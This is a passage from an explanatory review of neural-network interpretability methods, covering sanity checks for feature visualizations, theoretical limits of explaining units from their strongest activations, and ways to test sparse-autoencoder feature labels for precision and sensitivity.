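The human experiments are compatible with the sanity check. Participants did better than chance, so visualizations carry information about which photographs activate a unit. Someone can infer from an image full of fur that a unit responds strongly to dogs, even if the network's earlier layers process that image quite differently from a photograph of a dog. But the visualization alone doesn't justify claims about what those layers do with the photograph, such as that the network recognizes dogs by combining the ears and snouts shown in the image.

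### What a pass would mean

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check only on last-layer units, using one network and one visualization method, and they accept that other networks might give different results. Hidden units are harder to check because someone first has to decide which photographs their visualizations should resemble. A unit's top-activating photographs are the obvious choice, but they may show only one of the things the unit responds to.

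Passing this check would also be less informative than failing it. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass and not to the cows. A visualization of a realistic cow on grass would pass, because it would activate much the same units as the photographs do, but a researcher might still conclude from it that the unit detects cows. Top-activating photographs can mislead in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

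Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. If a visualization shows cat ears, for instance, a researcher could hypothesize that the unit responds to cat ears, then test this by measuring its activation on photographs with and without them. Geirhos and colleagues also advise looking at dataset examples alongside visualizations and running the check on any new visualization method.

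### Methods that stay closer to photographs

Several newer methods try to make visualizations more natural. One is MACO, the variant with fixed wave strengths, from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). It came out in the same month as the first version of the sanity check, and it is unclear whether its images would pass. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer provide some indirect evidence in *VITAL* (2025), where they fed MACO's class visualizations back into the networks that had produced them. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, assigned 29% of them to the intended class, compared with 21% for the standard 2017 method. An image that a network misclassifies is unlikely to follow the same path through it as photographs of the intended class.

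*Feature Accentuation* (2024) does report a version of the check. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and looks for an image $x$ that maximizes

$$f(x) - \lambda \,\lVert a_\ell(x) - a_\ell(x_0) \rVert,$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in a chosen layer $\ell$. The first term strengthens whatever activates the unit, while the second keeps the network's processing close to that of the original photograph. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At zero, the image drifts toward an ordinary visualization, and at very high values it hardly changes.

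Measured by Pearson correlation between activations, accentuated images made with a moderate $\lambda$ resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. Ordinary visualizations did not, which supports the finding of Geirhos and colleagues. The accentuated images did well partly because the method's second term directly rewards photograph-like activations in one layer. They can still mislead. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" unit in a photograph of an iguana, features of a school bus appeared, although the iguana had strongly inhibited that unit. The researchers therefore recommend adding a map of which parts of the original photograph influenced the unit, and hiding changes elsewhere. The result explains a unit's response to one photograph rather than describing the unit in general.

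VITAL moves further from activation maximization. Görgün and colleagues choose reference photographs, such as random members of a class, and optimize an image so that each channel's activations have a similar distribution to its activations on the references. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the synthetic image, and 2, 0 and 9 in the reference. The method matches them by rank, pushing the 5 toward 9, the 3 toward 2 and the 1 toward 0. This discourages motifs that repeat across the image, because they would produce too many high values. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in a visualization of a beak detector.

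ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of VITAL's class images correctly. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 67% of them, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret than those of competing methods. None of these tests compares activations layer by layer. VITAL would have an advantage in such a comparison because it already optimizes for photograph-like activations in several layers. But it matches only how often each value occurs in a channel, not where, so a position-by-position correlation could still be low.

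VITAL's dependence on reference photographs also brings back the problems of dataset examples. Its images for the "pineapple" class pointed to units that detect groups of fruit, because many of the training photographs show pineapples that way. If all the photographs for a class showed cows on grass, matching their activations would put grass in the image even if the unit did not respond to it. Weighting by contribution is meant to prevent this, but it is only as reliable as the method that estimates the contributions.

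## What do the strongest inputs leave out, and how can an explanation be tested?

Feature visualizations and top examples show only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, so anyone who explains the unit from them has to infer how it responds to all other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing only the extremes lets you guarantee almost nothing about the function's other values.

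### What the extremes guarantee

The theory treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes, in the visualization method's favor, that the method works perfectly, so the researcher knows the highest activation $f_{\max}$, the lowest activation $f_{\min}$ and the images on which they occur. A decoder is any rule, whether an algorithm or a person's judgment, that uses this information to predict the unit's activation on every image. The decoder's error is the largest difference between its prediction and the actual activation on any image.

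One decoder ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between the extremes, $m$. Activations never leave the range between the extremes, so Proposition 1 follows directly. The decoder never misses by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - m| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

According to Theorem 1, no decoder is guaranteed an error below half the function's range. For any decoder and any function in certain broad classes, such as neural networks or monotonic functions, the same class contains a function with identical extremes on which the decoder is off by at least half the range. Theorem 2 extends the result to the easier task of judging whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless the function is constant, every decoder fails at this task on some function with the same extremes.

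Two units with only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, as input show why:

$$f = 0.9a + 0.1(1-b), \qquad g = 0.1a + 0.9(1-b).$$

| Image (a, b) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have their only maximum at (1, 0) and their only minimum at (0, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But $f$ depends almost entirely on $a$, and $g$ almost entirely on $b$. A decoder has to make the same prediction for both units at (1, 1), so its prediction is off by at least 0.4 for one of them. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the error would be at least 0.49.

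The example also shows a limit to the argument that optimization isolates causes. The optimizer sets $b$ to zero for both units, even though this raises the activation of $g$ by 0.9 and that of $f$ by only 0.1. Everything in a perfect visualization may affect the unit, but the image doesn't show how much each part affects it.

Erhan and colleagues limited the image's overall intensity, which can restore that information for affine units like these, which compute a weighted sum plus a constant. If pixels could be negative but their squares had to add up to 1, the best image would be about (0.99, −0.11) for $f$ and (0.11, −0.99) for $g$.

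The extremes fully determine a constant function, which has the same value everywhere, and an affine function of one variable, which is the straight line through its two extremes. For convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter.

A known limit on how fast the activation can change, called a Lipschitz constant, helps narrow down the values between the minimum and maximum if it is small. Suppose $f$ has one input, a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. If its slope can't exceed 1, it must climb steadily, so its value halfway is 0.5. With a limit of 1.5, that value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. With a limit of 2, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the limit no longer helps there. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to have smaller constants,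 but Geirhos and colleagues could still manipulate the visualizations of one such network, which reduced its accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

They argue that the theory also covers top-activating examples, because two simple functions can have the same ten highest peaks and still differ near those peaks.

### How common is the worst case?

These theorems describe the worst case, but people do predict activations from visualizations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible, because a person's guesses may happen to suit a particular unit but would be wrong for another possible unit with the same extremes. They add that nobody currently knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

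This reply defends the theorems, but it doesn't show that visualizations often mislead. The theorems judge a decoder by its error on its single worst image, which might be a pattern of pixels that no camera would produce. They also don't show that training produces the misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones, but they leave open how often such functions arise in practice. If visualizations work, they work because of regularities in trained networks and natural images, which only measurement can establish.

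The link Geirhos and colleagues found between steadier gradients and easier units (see the previous section) suggests one such regularity. But it held only for the first few steps of the ascent and weakened when the average included all 512 steps.

### What weaker activations contribute

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss (the error that training minimizes) on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Then they ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the changes.

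| Photographs with the highest activations | Average share of a channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

A photograph in the top 15 matters almost nine times as much as an average one, but 15 photographs are too few to make up much of the total. The total includes the size of every change, whether it helps or hurts the network, so many tiny changes on ordinary photographs may add up to a large share of it.

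A channel's strongest inputs can mislead when its weaker inputs are different. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top examples alone would have suggested that it detected winter sports. Another channel was more consistent. It responded to birds throughout, though the kind of bird varied with the level of activation.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore explain a unit with a weighted list of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations:

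$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x).$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$, as estimated by a separate model, and $s(x)$ is the predicted activation. The list has at most ten concepts. The explanations were tested by replacing the real activations with predicted ones on new photographs and measuring how much the network's loss changed. They scored more than three times as high as explanations from earlier methods. Some of this advantage probably comes from using several concepts instead of one description.

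### Precision and recall

An explanation can fit every input that activates a unit and still wrongly predict activation on other inputs. In a made-up example, a researcher labels an SAE feature "harmful requests" and has 100,000 snippets of text, of which 1,000 contain a harmful request.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 240 | 760 |
| Other text | 10 | 98,990 |

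The label's precision is the share of active snippets that fit it, here 240 out of 250, or 96%. Its recall is the share of fitting snippets on which the feature is active, here 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Top examples are all active snippets, so they include none of the 760 harmful requests on which the feature was inactive. A feature that was active on 950 of the 1,000 could have the same top ten examples.

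Checking random inactive snippets hardly helps, because only about one in 130 is a harmful request that the feature missed. The same rarity limits the detection test, in which a language model uses the label to sort snippets into active and inactive. If the inactive snippets are a random sample, a model that applied the label perfectly would get 96% of the active snippets and 99% of the inactive ones right. The label would score highly even though the feature is inactive on three quarters of harmful requests.

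### Measuring sensitivity

Estimating recall requires new text that fits the feature's apparent meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 short snippets that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new snippets that activate it. They didn't give the model a label for the feature, because an overly broad label could by itself have lowered the score.

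They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A description of such a feature can predict its activations well, but the feature stays inactive on at least half of the similar texts.

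Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity. A score of two out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 6% to 51%. But chance can't easily explain the low scores as a group. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two would score 0.5 or less.

The language model might also have written texts that didn't match the feature's activating examples. To check, human annotators compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real texts that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between generated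 and real texts, but poorly matched texts are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

The 82 features are about 6% of the interpretable ones, but this figure doesn't describe the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the snippets were shortened. The second filter keeps them from mistaking missing context for poor sensitivity, but together the filters favor common and simple features, and the sensitivity of the other four fifths is unknown.

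Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The filter removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so these averages aren't strictly comparable. However, the decline remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often features were active, and also appeared across seven SAE designs in a separate collection of smaller SAEs.

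One known cause of poor sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead. A larger SAE has more room for specific features, which may explain part of the decline. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Gemma-2-9B. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's explanation matched its examples, and an expert noticed the gap only when reading both sets of examples side by side.

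### Testing with written examples

Researchers can also test a description of a unit by generating texts that fit it. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, generate ten texts for each description and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They report the share of pairs, each with one generated and one random text, in which the generated text activates the unit more strongly. This share would be about 0.5 for a useless description.

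This test can expose a label whose generated texts don't activate the unit at all, but a wrong label can still pass when the control texts are random. Suppose a unit responds to any mention of poison. Texts about poisoning someone, generated from the label "harmful requests", will activate it more than random texts will, so the label will pass. A better control is a near-miss, a text that resembles the generated ones but lacks the property the label names, such as a question about how to keep poison away from children.

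Near-misses also matter for features whose meanings seem simple. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested SAE features of Llama 3.1 and found unusual activations, such as a coffee feature activating on coffins. Random text rarely mentions coffins, so a researcher would have to think of testing similar words to find this. Ronge and colleagues also struggled to distinguish features with related themes, which is another reason to test a label against its closest alternatives.

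### Several descriptions for one unit

PRISM tries to account for units with several meanings before it tests their descriptions. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and uses a language model to describe each group. The table compares PRISM's scores with those of the best competing method for each model.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Best competing method |
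|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The best-of-five scores favor PRISM because it gets five attempts and the competing methods get one. Its average score is about the same as the best competitor's on GPT-2 XL and lower on the other models. On the Gemma features, texts written from PRISM's descriptions usually activated the feature less than random texts did. One possible reason is that PRISM chooses excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens, while an SAE feature may be active on only one or two of those tokens.

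*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also generates several explanations per neuron, but repeatedly revises each one based on how well it predicts the neuron's activations. Five rounds of revision raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. Like PRISM, it bases its explanations on strongly activating text, so neither method would have found the dog-like animals if they appeared only among the weaker activations.

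### Comparing independent explainers

Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to help people check automated labels. For each feature, it shows 20 examples, five from each quarter of the feature's activation range, alongside explanations from three language models. It highlights the phrases on which the explanations agree and gives each explanation three scores. Agreement makes it less likely that an explanation is one model's mistake. But all three explanations are based on activating examples, so they could agree on "harmful requests" even if the feature fails to activate on many harmful requests.

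Three experts used DECODE to sort 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B into categories. By their results, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others were noisy: their examples had no coherent pattern, so rewording the explanation could not help. But each expert categorized only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the remaining features.

To assess these labels, a researcher and a language model separately labeled 233 of the features, and the researcher then decided the final labels. Measured against these final labels, the experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, partly because the system had deliberately shown the experts ambiguous features. The estimate that about half the features are well explained is therefore rough.

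When Kim and colleagues sorted features by automated score thresholds alone, 58% of the noisy features in the reference set were labeled "well explained". The experts correctly identified far more of the noisy features, but they were also more likely to reject good explanations. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature activated, because the fixed examples weren't enough to answer some questions.

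Scores can also disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared several measures on 27 combinations of vision SAE, image model and dataset. One measure was how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from an explanation, and another was how similar the feature's activating images were. The two were not clearly correlated, and neither correlated strongly with the SAE's reconstruction accuracy or sparsity. The prediction score had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgments in a survey, but the survey covered only 14 images and two features. The prediction score also used only top-activating and random images, so a feature could score well despite behaving quite differently at moderate activations.
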